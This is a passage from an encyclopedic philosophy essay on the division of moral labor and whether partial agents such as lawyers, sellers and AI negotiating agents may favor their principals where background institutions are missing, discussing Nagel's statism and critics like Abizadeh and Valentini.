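# The Division of Moral Labor Where Background Institutions Are Missing

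## How fair rules permit agents to take sides

In moral and political philosophy, the division of moral labor is an arrangement in which institutions secure overall fairness while individuals pursue their own aims and act on their loyalties within the rules. Philosophers use it to explain why a decent person may take sides. A lawyer argues for one client, and a sales agent tries to get a good price for one firm. Few people think either does wrong, although each gives some people's interests more weight than others'. A person, firm or AI system that acts this way is a partial agent, and the person or organization it acts for is its principal.

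The usual defense of partial agents depends on background institutions (courts, taxes, regulators, property law and public services) to keep private dealings fair over time. In many places these institutions are weak or corrupt, and most operate only within national borders, which trade and software cross. Philosophers disagree about what partial agents owe to outsiders where these institutions are missing.

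### The lawyer and the seller

*Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* (Wasserman 1990), a review of the legal philosopher David Luban's book *Lawyers and Justice*, describes two principles behind the standard view of a lawyer's job. Partisanship requires her to do everything the law allows to improve her client's chances, and nonaccountability frees her of moral responsibility for doing it. Richard Wasserstrom worried, in an essay summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25*, that this role makes lawyers amoral toward everyone except the client. The standard reply defends the role by appealing to the rest of the legal process, in which the other side has a lawyer too, a judge holds both to the same rules, and the loser can usually appeal.

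That reply covers fewer cases than lawyers tend to assume. Luban accepts full partisanship only in criminal defense, and perhaps for other poor or vulnerable clients who face a powerful, state-like institution, where it helps offset the imbalance of power. For ordinary civil suits he finds only a pragmatic justification, which is that a society with this history has no better way to settle disputes.

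Competition allows sellers to pursue their own interests, roughly as the courtroom allows lawyers to take their clients' side. Heath explains how in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*. With one seller and one buyer, either can secure any price that leaves both better off by making a believable take-it-or-leave-it offer. A second seller makes such an offer less believable, since each seller fears being left with unsold goods and can avoid it by undercutting the other. Prices fall until the market clears. The sellers would rather not compete like this, but antitrust law widely forbids them to agree to stop. Their competition benefits buyers and anyone who uses prices to judge what is scarce.

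Heath argues that the benefit comes from the rules and hardly at all from the seller's motives. Athletes who train longer and those who take steroids are both trying to beat their rivals, and only the rules limit the contest to training. He calls for much more moral restraint inside the firm, where managers hold power over subordinates and the market's checks are absent.

AI systems now do this kind of work too. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe products that negotiate bills over the phone, call small businesses for prices and run outbound sales. They test models on cases such as a used-car sale in which the owner asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000 and wants to keep that from the buyer. They count six kinds of failure, including revealing the owner's minimum and giving in under pressure, but not unfairness to the buyer. That is reasonable in a test of loyalty,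 but it leaves the buyer's protection to something outside the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) assigns that role to the law, proposing that an AI agent be loyal to its principal except when its actions violate the law. Existing agency law already protects outsiders to a degree because, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains, third parties could never rely on agents if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disavow the bad ones. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) aims more broadly for the company's model Claude to be helpful to society as well as to the people it works for.

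### The argument in steps

The reasoning behind these cases runs as follows.

1. Everyone's interests count equally.
2. Institutions can protect those interests better than individuals can by acting one at a time.
3. Individuals who comply with fair institutions may therefore favor their own projects, families and clients.
4. So the permission depends on the institutions doing their part.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, described a "moral division of labor between the individual and society", in which private individualism is acceptable against a background of impersonal benevolence from public bodies. Cohen (1993), reviewing Nagel's later book *Equality and Partiality*, traces the demand for equality to a split within each person. Everyone has her own commitments but can also step back and see that what happens to a stranger matters just as much. A legitimate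 system has to satisfy both standpoints, so that nobody can object that it neglects her interests or requires too much of her.

Taxation is Nagel's example of something that institutions can do and individuals cannot. Someone who earns $2,000 a year commits robbery if he takes the wallet of someone who earns $100,000 at gunpoint. But Nagel thinks the government can legitimately withhold part of the larger salary in tax and spend some of it on food stamps for the poorer person, because an institution designed for the purpose imposes the tax impersonally. Private acts that are each permissible would not together produce the same result.

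The permission has limits even where institutions work well. Nagel observes that nobody can acquire an obligation to kill indebted gamblers by signing on as a Mafia hit man, or take on a commitment to serve her own children in complete disregard of everyone else. Samuel Scheffler, in a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, presents the division of moral labor as a strategy for accommodating diverse values and denies that it is an apology for economic self-interest. Obeying the rules may not be enough, because institutions also need people to support them. Cohen reports Nagel's fear that democratic politics encourages citizens to treat public bodies as means to private ends. For example, a firm that lobbies to cripple the competition authority can hardly excuse its conduct by appealing to competition.

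Wasserman raises a different objection, that a good institution may not justify every act done under it. In the Lake Pleasant case, lawyers defending a man against a murder charge learned from him of two more victims, teenagers who were still officially missing. The lawyers kept the secret while the families went on hoping. Luban defends them by arguing that the adversary system protects people against the state, that it needs zealous criminal defense, that zealous defense needs confidentiality, and that confidentiality required their silence. Wasserman is willing to assume that the practice of confidentiality is necessary, but he denies that the lawyers' silence in this case was, because a discreet tip to the authorities would hardly have damaged criminal defense in general.

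The natural answer, which Nagel adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls, is that a good practice can rule out weighing benefits and harms case by case. Confidentiality is not worth much to a client if the lawyer can break it whenever she sees more benefit than harm in doing so. But this answer works only while the practice is a good one, so the lawyer's excuse depends even more on the condition of the institution.

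### Why Rawls gives the task to institutions

Rawls's main worry was background justice, the fair starting conditions that private agreements need if their results are to be fair. His opponent, the libertarian Robert Nozick, held that any outcome is just if people begin with just holdings and every later transfer is fair. As Abizadeh (2007) reconstructs Rawls's reply in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, Rawls agrees with Nozick as long as the conditions for fair exchange last, but argues that fair exchanges themselves erode those conditions.

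In a hypothetical valley, a hundred families own farms of equal size. A bad harvest leads some of them to sell at the going price. The buyers leave the enlarged farms to their children, who can afford to buy again in the next bad year. After three generations, a dozen families own most of the land, and everyone else has to bargain with them for work. Although no one has cheated, a wage agreement in the valley is now less fair than it would have been at the start.

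Rawls thought that no rule for individuals could have prevented this. *Cosmopolitanism and the Evolution of Institutions* (2025) quotes his example, which also concerns inheritance. The rule would have to make parents adjust what they leave to their children according to the combined effect of everybody's bequests on the next generation. No parent knows enough to do that, and trying would be an enormous burden.

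Rawls therefore divides the work between institutions and individuals. As Zanitelli (2019) explains in *Rawls and private law*, income and inheritance taxes make the large corrections, while people follow simple rules in their own dealings, such as those against fraud and duress. They can then get on with their lives "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system" the corrections are being made. Abizadeh finds two claims here. The first is that full justice is impossible without such institutions, and the second is that applying principles of justice to institutions alone is the best way to achieve any justice at all. Partial agents need the second claim because it excuses them from weighing distribution in their own deals. It is also harder to believe than the first where there are no working institutions to apply the principles to.

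Rawls calls a society's main institutions, taken together as one system, the basic structure. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls (1978) includes in it the political constitution, the legally recognized forms of property, the organization of the economy and the nature of the family. Background justice was one of his reasons for starting with the basic structure. Martin (2016) points out that he also cared about how deeply these institutions shape people's life chances and even their hopes.

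Calling the basic structure the "subject" of justice can lead readers to confuse two ideas, which Abizadeh calls the site and the scope of justice. The site is what principles of justice regulate, such as laws, institutions or personal conduct. The scope is the set of people who have claims of justice on one another. For example, we are asking about site when we ask whether a surgeon who holds out for higher pay acts unjustly, and about scope when we ask whether a coffee grower in Honduras has claims of justice on a roaster in Hamburg.

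G. A. Cohen disagreed with Rawls about the site of justice, and *The Domain of Distributive Justice* (Macleod, 2012) examines his critique. In *A Mooring for Ethical Life*, Melenovsky summarizes Cohen's view as holding that justice is one general demand that applies to individual actions as much as to institutions. Melenovsky also discusses Liam Murphy's more practical objection that people who treat justice as a virtue of institutions alone cannot always do what would directly advance it in an unjust world. If Cohen is right, partial agents have less freedom than they suppose, even under fair institutions. Murphy's objection matters most where institutions have failed. Disputes about the scope of justice usually begin from the absence of a global basic structure. Nagel came to argue that justice requires a sovereign, while Abizadeh asks whether institutions are a precondition of justice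 or a means to it.

### Four ways institutions can be missing

Sometimes no institution reaches both parties to a deal. A seller in one country and a buyer in another may each live under decent laws at home, yet no tax system corrects the inequalities that build up between them. Their interests still count equally, but they can no longer rely on somebody else to make the corrections. Rawls saw this gap and set it aside because he thought a theory should begin with a more or less self-sufficient society and be extended later. *Cosmopolitanism and the Evolution of Institutions* argues that trade has made such societies rare for much of history, since background justice can erode wherever people can transfer and accumulate property. Scheffler and the philosopher Miriam Ronzoni, on whose work the article builds, are more cautious and leave open whether dealings across borders have yet created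 a global problem of background justice. The inheritance example supports the article's view, since nothing in it is modern or complicated, but it doesn't show how much any single deal contributes.

An institution can also exist but lack capacity, as when a country has an excellent labor code and only a handful of inspectors. In Ronzoni's version of the problem, institutions need the power to maintain fair conditions, and Scheffler suggests that globalization may make this difficult for any single society, even in its own citizens' transactions. An agent in such a country still knows what the written rules require. But the rules no longer protect the other side, so for the time being it is false there that institutions provide this protection better than individuals do. The agent also loses assurance, which is good reason to believe that others will comply too, so that its own compliance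 is not exploited or wasted. Heath's athletes are in this position when one of them takes steroids and nobody tests, because the rest must then do the same or give up any chance of winning.

A capable institution may be unjust. Suppose the courts enforce every judgment and the tax office collects every bill, but the law bars one ethnic group from owning land. Greater capacity then makes matters worse for that group. Compliance no longer helps to protect everyone, so it cannot give the agent a right to favor its own side. Wasserman makes the same point about lawyers, remarking that when an institution justifies a role and the role justifies an act, the justification is only as strong as its weakest link. Nagel sees no substitute for refusal in extreme cases, where an office requires judicial murder or a war of aggression. Most injustice is milder, and the agent's position is then less clear,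 since a somewhat biased court may still protect the other side better than no court would.

Several institutions may also claim authority over the same matter and conflict. For example, two countries' courts may both assert jurisdiction over one contract, or a national registry may record one owner for a field while the local chiefs recognize another. Each institution could be fair and effective on its own, but Rawls's definition requires institutions that fit together into one system, and these do not. "Compliance" then has no single meaning, and an agent can pick whichever rule suits its principal and still claim to have obeyed the law. The proposal in *AI Agents and the Law* has the same problem, because requiring agents to be loyal within the law sets a definite limit only once someone has settled whose law applies.

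The four-step argument shows that working institutions are enough to permit partiality, but not that they are necessary. Nagel himself offers another ground, that people need some exclusivity to form attachments and make arrangements they can rely on, and this need remains when there are no courts. Rawls's point about practicable rules also makes it awkward to tie the permission to institutions, since a parent who cannot calculate the distant effects of a bequest is no more able to do so in a country without a tax office. But the stranger's interests still count for as much as before, and without institutions no one has the job of protecting them. Heath's treatment of managers hints that restraint should grow as the checks weaken. This leaves open whether the permission to be partial lapses, shrinks or survives when the institutions are missing.

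## Nagel's argument that justice requires a sovereign

Thomas Nagel's later work implies that people are still largely permitted to be partial when their actions affect people in other countries. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that people owe one another distributive justice only if they live under the same sovereign, an authority that makes law for a population and has a monopoly of force to back it up. Philosophers call this position statism. Its opponents, cosmopolitans, think everyone in the world has claims of distributive justice on everyone else.

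Nagel cites figures, already a few years old in 2005, showing that almost 20 percent of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day and more than 45 percent on less than two, while the 15 percent in high-income economies averaged $75 a day. He calls this a disaster on any view and thinks the better-off must help, whatever justice requires. His question is about inequality beyond severe need. If nobody were hungry but a child born in Norway could still expect ten times the income of a child born in Malawi, cosmopolitans would call that unjust, but Nagel thinks it probably wouldn't be.

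Nagel has two arguments, one from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes and one from Rawls. They support different conclusions, though they are easy to confuse.

### The Hobbesian strand

Hobbes held that people can discover the principles of justice by reasoning but cannot live by them outside a sovereign state. Nagel defends this view by arguing that most theories of justice require large numbers of people to coordinate their conduct. A fair property system, for example, exists only if nearly everyone respects holdings, pays taxes and obeys the courts, year after year. No individual can create such a system alone, and without assurance that others will do their part, no one has much reason to act as if it existed. Nagel thinks voluntary agreements cannot provide that assurance in large populations, so a central authority must settle the rules and be able to enforce them. He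 concludes that only a sovereign can create the kind of institution that could be just.

Hobbes's argument for a sovereign assumed that people follow rules out of self-interest. Nagel claims that the argument still works if they care about justice for its own sake. Suppose forty coffee roasters in different countries all sincerely want growers to get a fair price. They still have to agree on a fair price, and their honest estimates will differ. Each also needs to know that the others will pay it, because a roaster who pays a third more than her competitors may lose her customers and end up buying from no growers. A few cheats could break up the arrangement. Nagel concludes that without a sovereign, good motives have no practical outlet except a willingness to support just institutions if they ever become possible.

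That last step is too strong. A roaster who cannot establish a fair system may still be able to pay her own growers somewhat more. Assurance also comes in degrees, and repeated dealings and reputation provide some of it. Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents cooperate without an enforcer. Nagel's argument is more convincing about whole systems, since nobody has built anything like a tax system for a large population out of promises alone.

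The bigger limitation of this argument is that cosmopolitans can accept it. They can agree that global justice would require a global sovereign and regard the division of the world into states as an unfortunate obstacle, perhaps a permanent one. Foreigners could still have claims of justice that no institution can satisfy, just as people in a village without a doctor can still be ill. If they do, an agent who drives a hard bargain with them is taking advantage of the lack of an institution to satisfy their claims. Nagel needs his second argument to show that foreigners have no such claims.

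### The political strand

Nagel calls his view the political conception of justice. Its main argument has seven steps.

1. Different kinds of relationship call for different moral principles.
2. Arbitrary inequalities, which come from things nobody controls, such as inborn talent or the wealth of one's parents, are not unjust wherever they occur.
3. A state forces its members to obey its rules and also makes those rules in their name. They are its subjects and, in a sense, the joint authors of its laws.
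4. This double role makes them responsible for the inequalities that the rules produce or allow, and it entitles them to ask why they should accept them.
5. The state can give a good answer only if it treats its members as equals, which includes reducing arbitrary inequalities.
6. People do not have this relationship with the members of other states, and justice does not require them to enter into it.
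7. So they do not owe those people full distributive justice.

Nagel starts from Rawls's objection to utilitarianism, which holds that a principle suited to a single life can be wrong for a group. One person may sensibly accept pain now for a larger benefit later, but a society may not inflict pain on some people just because others will benefit more. In the same way, a principle that suits fellow citizens could be wrong for the world. This shows only that different standards are possible, and Nagel accepts that he has to explain what makes the cases different.

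Nobody deserves to be born in Norway any more than they deserve rich parents. Nagel admits it is somewhat surprising that one arbitrary fact, membership in a society, should determine where other arbitrary facts become objectionable. He says the size of the effect on people's lives cannot be what matters, because a country's immigration policy can have an enormous effect on foreigners without giving them a claim to equal consideration.

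Nagel's argument rests on how a state involves its members' wills. A citizen who voted against the government still has to pay its taxes, and the state expects her to treat its laws as binding. It also acts on her behalf when it borrows money or goes to war. Since nobody asked whether she wanted this role, Nagel thinks the state owes her a justification. He says citizens "have standing to ask why we should accept" the inequalities their institutions allow (quoted in *Nagel on Global Justice*, philosophy class notes from Pomona College, 2018).

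Nagel compares the obligations of citizenship with those of marriage. People who marry take on obligations to each other, but nobody has a duty to take them on by marrying. He accepts, as Hobbes and Kant do, that everyone has a duty to help create or support some state. But that duty is meant to secure peace and basic rights, which people can do with whatever community is at hand.

The argument for the division of moral labor began from the premise that everyone's interests count equally. Nagel now changes that argument by denying that morality exerts a universal pressure toward equal concern, which is how he resists cosmopolitanism. He keeps a thinner kind of equality, in which everyone has the same basic rights and no one is excluded in advance from becoming a fellow citizen. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that, from the impersonal standpoint, what happens to a stranger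 matters just as much. He says that he finds the choice difficult and that cosmopolitanism has considerable moral appeal. He also remarks that his view is very convenient for people in rich countries, though this does not make it false.

Nagel's argument is weakest where it connects responsibility to equality. A student in the Pomona class could not see what being responsible for a society's rules had to do with reducing arbitrary inequality, and the instructor agreed. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (Miklosi 2016) tries to supply the missing reasoning before rejecting it. In Miklosi's reconstruction, Nagel assumes that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Often no individual is responsible, because the inequality results from many acts that are each permissible. A group can be responsible, but only if it is organized well enough to count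 as an agent.

Miklosi borrows an account of such groups from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Suppose the three members of a town council agree that they should repair a bridge if and only if it is unsafe and the town can afford the repair. Ana thinks the bridge is unsafe and the town can afford to repair it. Ben thinks it is unsafe but the town can't afford to repair it. Chloe thinks the town can afford the repair but the bridge is safe. A majority believes the bridge is unsafe, and a majority believes the town can afford the repair, yet a majority also opposes the repair. To be consistent, the council needs a procedure that sometimes overrules a majority of its members. Its decisions then don't simply add up its members' opinions, and it makes sense to hold the council itself responsible.

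This reasoning has an odd result in the valley where a dozen families came to own most of the land. If the valley has no government, nobody is responsible for the pattern of ownership, so it isn't unjust. If the valley has a legislature that could tax large bequests and chooses not to, the same pattern may be unjust. Yet the landless families bargain from the same weak position in both cases. The legislature makes a remedy possible, but it is hard to see why the families' complaint should depend on that. Miklosi concludes that injustice does not require a responsible agent. He adds that even if it did, Nagel's own account of authority and justice would apply to the system of states as a whole, not to each state separately.

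Nagel also needs to show that duties of equality hold only among people who share a state. Even if shared subjection to a state creates such duties, something else might create them too. Abizadeh makes this point against Michael Blake, who defends a related view based on coercion. Sangiovanni (2015), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, also argues against Blake that egalitarian justice can apply without coercion.

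### What people owe without a common state

Nagel thinks some duties hold between any two people, whether or not they share institutions. Nobody may kill, enslave or coerce others, or deny them freedom of speech or religion. These duties can be demanding, since one may not kill an innocent person even to save one's own life.

People also have humanitarian duties to relieve severe need wherever it occurs. Nagel says we must free others from extreme threats and obstacles if we can do so without seriously sacrificing our own ends. These duties depend on how badly off people are in absolute terms, so if even the poorest societies reached a decent minimum, the duties would require no further redistribution, however rich the other societies became.

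Nagel says that we must pursue our own ends within limits that leave others free to pursue theirs. He doesn't list honesty separately, but this requirement plausibly rules out fraud, since a person deceived about a deal cannot judge whether it serves her purposes.

Otherwise, bargaining across borders is free, with two qualifications. Nagel regards active support for an unjust foreign regime as a secondary offense against justice, even though that state is mainly responsible for its own citizens. He also thinks considerations of humanity should temper negotiations between states. For example, he calls it indecent for rich countries to pay farm subsidies that shut poor countries' products out of the market, and he thinks poor societies should be able to benefit from their lower labor costs.

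On Nagel's view, an agent buying cocoa for a large manufacturer from a cooperative in a much poorer country may take advantage of the fact that the farmers have only one other offer. The agent may not threaten them, and presumably may not lie to them. If the farmers are malnourished, people who can help ought to do so, but that duty falls on many people besides the manufacturer and doesn't require any particular price for cocoa.

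Within one country, the agent could defend a hard bargain by pointing to the tax and labor laws in the background. Nagel says agreements between states are "pure" contracts, with no such background to guarantee that their results are just. He takes much the same view of his own economic relationship with workers in Brazil or the Philippines. He says socio-economic justice does not apply to the results of such dealings, whereas a libertarian would say the parties' agreement makes them just.

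The cocoa buyer therefore keeps its freedom to bargain, but it can no longer defend that freedom by saying that other institutions will correct the results. It can say only that the farmers have no claim to a correction. Harry (2005), in *Nagel's Atlas*, a blog post about A. J. Julius's critique of Nagel, applies Nagel's view to individuals. When states fail to redistribute from rich countries to poor ones, whether a person should give up some of her own resources to make up for it is not, on this view, a question of justice.

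### Why trade bodies do not change this

The cocoa deal does take place within institutions. Nagel lists many that the world economy relies on, including patents, rules on tariffs and subsidies, and the right of governments to borrow money that later governments must repay. Some philosophers, such as Brian Barry and Charles Beitz, have argued that this much interdependence is enough for distributive justice to apply.

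Nagel disagrees because states create these institutions by bargaining in their own interests, and the institutions then act on behalf of those states. The World Trade Organization, for example, deals with Brazil, which is responsible to a Brazilian coffee grower. It does not make rules in the grower's name or ask him to accept its authority. International networks of officials work similarly. In the Basel Committee, central bankers agree on standards for banks and then apply them at home under their own governments' authority. Nagel thinks this holds even when a country would lose a great deal by staying out, because he distinguishes a strong incentive to join from an authority that can force its members to obey.

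Nagel also considers a compromise in which duties of justice grow with the strength of the institutions people share. A New Yorker would owe most to the person who irons his shirts in New York, but he would still owe something to the worker in the Philippines who assembled his computer. Nagel finds this sliding scale less plausible than either cosmopolitanism or his own view, because he thinks cooperation for mutual benefit, however extensive, cannot by itself create a duty to treat people as equals. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel defend an intermediate position.

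Critics find the resulting all-or-nothing standard hard to believe. Chris Bertram, commenting on Harry's post, sees something silly in a view on which global justice would apply from the first day of a world state but not at all the day before. Another commenter, James Wimberley, points out that European Union law gives him a right to live in Spain that binds the Spanish courts and parliament, although the Union is not a state.

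Nagel describes European court rulings and decisions under the North American Free Trade Agreement as partial limits on sovereignty, and he points out that national courts carry them out. That is a fair description of how enforcement works, but it leaves open whether responsibility for the results can be divided when authority is divided between a state and a union of states. Nagel says it can't, because partial authority does not make people joint authors of the rules, even to a small extent. This argument is less convincing for the European Union, which has an elected parliament, than for a tariff agreement.

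### The path through unjust power

Nagel expects global justice, if it ever comes, to begin with institutions that are plainly unjust. He argues that states have usually acquired power before legitimacy. Rulers concentrated power for their own purposes, and their subjects then demanded a say in its use. He gives the United States as an example. The thirteen former colonies could agree to unite only by protecting slavery, and the struggle for equality since then has depended on the survival of the central government they created.

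Rich countries want stronger global institutions to deal with problems such as climate change and trade, but they do not want the wider obligations that might follow. Nagel sees a similar reluctance to give up sovereignty in the US refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol and the International Criminal Court. He therefore thinks that the path from anarchy to justice must go through injustice, in his words as translated from the Spanish. He thinks powerful states will most likely build global bodies that suit themselves, and the people affected will then have institutions to make demands on.

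Nagel calls this prediction a speculation and bases it on a broad reading of how nation-states developed. It is independent of the political strand, since a cosmopolitan could accept it. But together the two have the uncomfortable implication that creating a powerful global institution would make the world more unjust at first, because the institution would fall short of standards of justice that did not apply before. A government could therefore avoid injustice by keeping global institutions weak, and on Nagel's view it would have no duty of justice to do otherwise.

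### A ruler who claims no authority

Julius objects that, on Nagel's conditions, a ruler who coerces people without claiming to act in their name would owe them no distributive justice, whereas one who claimed to represent them would. Abizadeh calls this perverse. A tyrant could exempt himself from justice by relying on force alone, and the closer his rule came to slavery, the less anyone could criticize it as unjust. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, compares Nagel's position with the case of a highwayman, who surely needs to justify pointing a gun at someone even though he does not claim to act in the victim's name.

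The highwayman is the easiest case for Nagel. Robbery violates a basic right, so it is wrong whether or not robbers owe their victims a fair distribution of anything. Nagel can condemn slavery in the same way. A ruler who seizes a province, keeps everyone fed, and gives all the profits from its mines to one favored clan is a harder case. The other inhabitants seem to have a complaint about the favoritism as well as the conquest. If the ruler never claims any authority over them, Nagel's theory can't account for their complaint about the favoritism.

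Nagel anticipated part of this problem when the legal scholar Robert Post asked him about colonies and military occupations. He replied that such governments owe justice to the people they rule. They claim to govern by more than force, he said, because they impose a system of law that they expect people to uphold and that is supposed to serve those people's interests. In that broad sense, they rule in their subjects' name. Abizadeh answers that however broadly Nagel reads this condition, it must exclude some cases of pure coercion, or it would add nothing to the requirement of coercion.

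The published defense of Nagel extends his reply to states in general. On this view, actual states, and the imaginary ones that matter to the argument, claim that people have a duty to obey them, so they meet Nagel's condition and Julius's tyrant is not exempt from the requirements of justice. This is convincing as a description of governments, and very few rulers would qualify for the exemption. Even brutal governments hold trials, call disobedience a crime, and expect officials to follow orders when nobody is watching.

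But the defense weakens the original argument. Nagel's citizens could question their society's inequalities because they were, in some sense, responsible for them. A farmer under colonial rule has to obey the governor's decrees, but it would be strange to call him responsible for them. If a demand for obedience is enough to give him a claim to justice, the argument no longer needs the idea of joint authorship. If real authorship is necessary, the farmer loses his claim and Julius's objection returns. Members of the Pomona class raised a version of this problem when they asked whether Nagel's case for equality would be weaker in a monarchy than in a democracy.

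Nagel could drop the requirement of joint authorship and say that people have a claim to justice against whoever rules them. That would explain why a tyrant's subjects have such a claim, but it would make it harder to deny the same claim to foreigners whom a state also coerces.

### Coercion at the border

States use force against foreigners to keep them out. Nagel replies that immigration laws "are simply enforced against the nationals of other states", who do not have to accept or uphold them. So, he argues, the state does not have to explain to them why it did not give their interests equal weight, as long as it respects their basic rights. He says these rights can make it wrong to turn people away in extreme circumstances, and he mentions political asylum.

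Abizadeh objects that this, like the tyrant's exemption, would let a state escape the demands of justice by denying foreigners any standing. He also argues that border controls do much more than keep strangers at a distance. Many people sell everything they own and risk their lives to cross a border, which suggests that much depends on which side they live on. Borders also determine who may take which job, so they, like property and contract law, help set the terms of economic life. A migrant worker experiences both border controls and these laws as rules that a state will enforce against him.

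Nagel's defenders maintain that foreigners at the border are not asked to accept the coercion they face. This is in tension with their answer to Julius, where it was enough for a state to claim that people have a duty to obey. States seem to make that claim about immigration law too. Many of them don't just physically block unauthorized entry but make it an offense and punish those who commit it.

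The defenders could point out that a state demands more of its subjects, who pay taxes, give evidence in court and may serve in the army, than of foreigners, who only have to stay out. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and Nagel's theory is supposed to rest on a difference in kind. It also fits poorly with the case of a migrant on a temporary visa who pays taxes and can be deported for changing employers.

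Still, showing that border coercion needs a justification does not settle what kind it needs. Blake argues that different forms of coercion call for different justifications. A would-be immigrant might have a right to a hearing and to reasons he could accept without having a right to an equal share of the country's wealth. Abizadeh thinks no version of the coercion theory can limit distributive justice to a single state once it accounts for coercion at the border. His examples show that Nagel dismisses the need for a justification too quickly, but they leave some room for a standard between humanitarian aid and full equality.

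### Coercion through economic rules

A country can also lose control over its future without anyone using force at a border. Valentini gives the example of tax competition, in which governments lower taxes to attract investment and so force others to do the same. Farm subsidies in Europe and the United States reduce the incomes of farmers in developing countries. Loan conditions set by the International Monetary Fund can prevent a government from managing its own economy. Statists who focus on coercion usually set such cases aside because nobody issues commands backed by threats.

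Valentini thinks they are using too narrow an idea of coercion. She argues that liberals object to coercion because it restricts freedom, and that threats are only one way to restrict it. On her wider definition, one agent coerces another by placing significant limits on the other's freedom that it could have foreseen and avoided. A company head who fires half the staff coerces them in this sense, though possibly with good reason. Someone who locks the front door without knowing that her flatmate has forgotten her keys does not, because she could not have foreseen the result. Taking the last biscuit is too trivial to count.

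Valentini calls this interactional coercion. Systemic coercion works through rules that enough people support, and no single agent has to be in charge of it. She finds both kinds today. Interactional coercion between states calls for principles on when they may interfere with one another, while systemic coercion through the global economy calls for principles of socio-economic justice. She accuses statists of a "fetishism of state coercion", arguing that people restricted one another's freedom before states existed and that a state is often part of the solution. Kant likewise held that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to leave the state of nature and live under common law.

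Valentini's argument depends heavily on how she defines coercion. She says she isn't trying to capture the word's ordinary meaning, and many people would hesitate to say that a company coerces the workers it lays off. Nagel could accept everything she says about trade and taxes and reply that he has already considered effects of this kind. In his view, even very large effects on foreigners do not create a claim to equality, because foreigners had no part in making the policies that cause them. Calling those effects coercion doesn't answer him, but Valentini gives a reason to think he chose the wrong starting point, since a loss of freedom can matter just as much to someone who had no part in making the rule.

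Tax competition is more troubling for Nagel because it affects duties he accepts. He holds that a state owes its own citizens distributive justice, which usually requires revenue. Suppose a small country taxes company profits to pay for schools in its poorest districts. A neighbor cuts its own rate to almost nothing, the companies move their profits there, and the schools lose their funding. The families in those districts now lack something that Nagel's own view entitles them to as a matter of justice, and their government may be unable to provide it alone. Nagel says states have a right to be left alone only if they do not harm others, so he may be able to condemn the neighbor's policy. But he would first have to explain when a tax cut counts as harm and when it is just hard bargaining.

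## Whether institutions are a precondition of justice or a means to it

Statists and cosmopolitans mostly agree that justice requires institutions. Abizadeh distinguishes three meanings of "requires", only one of which allows a statist to conclude that people in different states have no claims of distributive justice on one another.

A criminal trial shows the difference. A person has no claim to a fair trial until someone accuses her of a crime, and nobody has a duty to accuse people so that they can have trials. Abizadeh calls the accusation an existence condition. An impartial judge is a constitutive condition, because impartial judgment is part of what a fair trial is. A courthouse is an instrumental condition, a means of holding the trial properly. If a town has accused someone but lacks an impartial judge or a courthouse, she still has her claim, and the town has to find what is missing.

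If background institutions are an existence condition of justice, duties of justice arise only where those institutions exist, so foreigners have no complaint of justice when they are missing beyond the border. If they are a constitutive or an instrumental condition, their absence is a reason to create them, and the only excuse for not doing so is that it can't be done.

Statists who follow Rawls often argue that the basic structure is the primary subject of justice, that no global basic structure exists, and that justice is therefore not global. Abizadeh objects that the first premise concerns the site of justice, while the conclusion concerns its scope. The argument works only if a basic structure must also exist before demands of justice can arise, and he thinks Rawls's case for the division of moral labor suggests that this is not so.

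### Two islands

Abizadeh compares three situations, which a pair of islands can illustrate. In the first, the islands have never had any contact, and one is much richer than the other. Abizadeh takes this part of Rawls's theory to imply that the point of justice is to regulate people's dealings. If so, interaction is an existence condition of justice. The poorer islanders then have no claim to a share of the wealth, and no one has to start trading with them to give them such a claim.

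Now suppose that one government rules both islands and reserves fishing licenses for people born on the larger one. The islanders share a basic structure, but it is unjust. Justice plainly requires the government to change the rule. The smaller island's fishermen have a claim to fair institutions even though the existing ones are unfair.

In the last situation, the islanders trade and lend to one another every day but share no courts, taxes or property law. After some decades, lenders on one island own most of the boats on the other. Abizadeh holds that the islanders ought to create institutions to keep their dealings fair, if feasible.

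Statists dispute this last answer, but it follows from Rawls's reasoning. Rawls gave institutions the job of restoring fair conditions because ordinary dealings erode them. If people had no claim to fair conditions until institutions existed, losing those conditions would wrong nobody where institutions were missing, and Rawls would have had no reason of justice to introduce them. So the argument supports only the instrumental reading, and it implies a demand to build institutions where they are missing. The argument does not settle whether anyone must keep building them when others refuse.

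Abizadeh leaves open a variation on the first situation. Two societies might have no dealings with each other, yet one might poison the downstream lakes that the other depends on. Some philosophers would say that this effect on people's lives is enough to create claims of justice, even without interaction.

Rawls also started with the basic structure because it deeply affects people's prospects. That reason could make powerful institutions an existence condition of justice, since the effect would not occur without them. But then statists would have to show that the effects stop at the border. Rawls later attributed a poor country's prospects mainly to its own political culture. Abizadeh replies that international factors help shape that culture.

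Martin prefers the constitutive reading. She argues that the basic structure not only secures fair results but also leaves people free to run their own lives without applying principles of justice to every decision. Abizadeh says his conclusion would hold on this reading too, since a missing part of justice calls for action just as a missing tool does. But the difference could matter to a firm that offers a substitute. If a voluntary fund somehow produced the same distribution as a fair tax system, it would serve as a means to justice, but people would still lack an institution that Martin considers part of justice itself.

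### Freeman's case for political cooperation

The philosopher Samuel Freeman defends Rawls's focus on a single society. He would deny that the trading islanders have claims of distributive justice on one another, because they lack the shared institutions that such claims presuppose. His argument begins with the purpose of Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. In *The Law of Peoples, Social Cooperation, Human Rights, and Distributive Justice*, Freeman (2006) reads the principle as a guide to designing property law and the other institutions that make production and exchange possible, not as a rule for sharing out goods or relieving poverty. The principle therefore needs a legislature to apply it and a legal system to apply it to, and he thinks no feasible global state could supply them.

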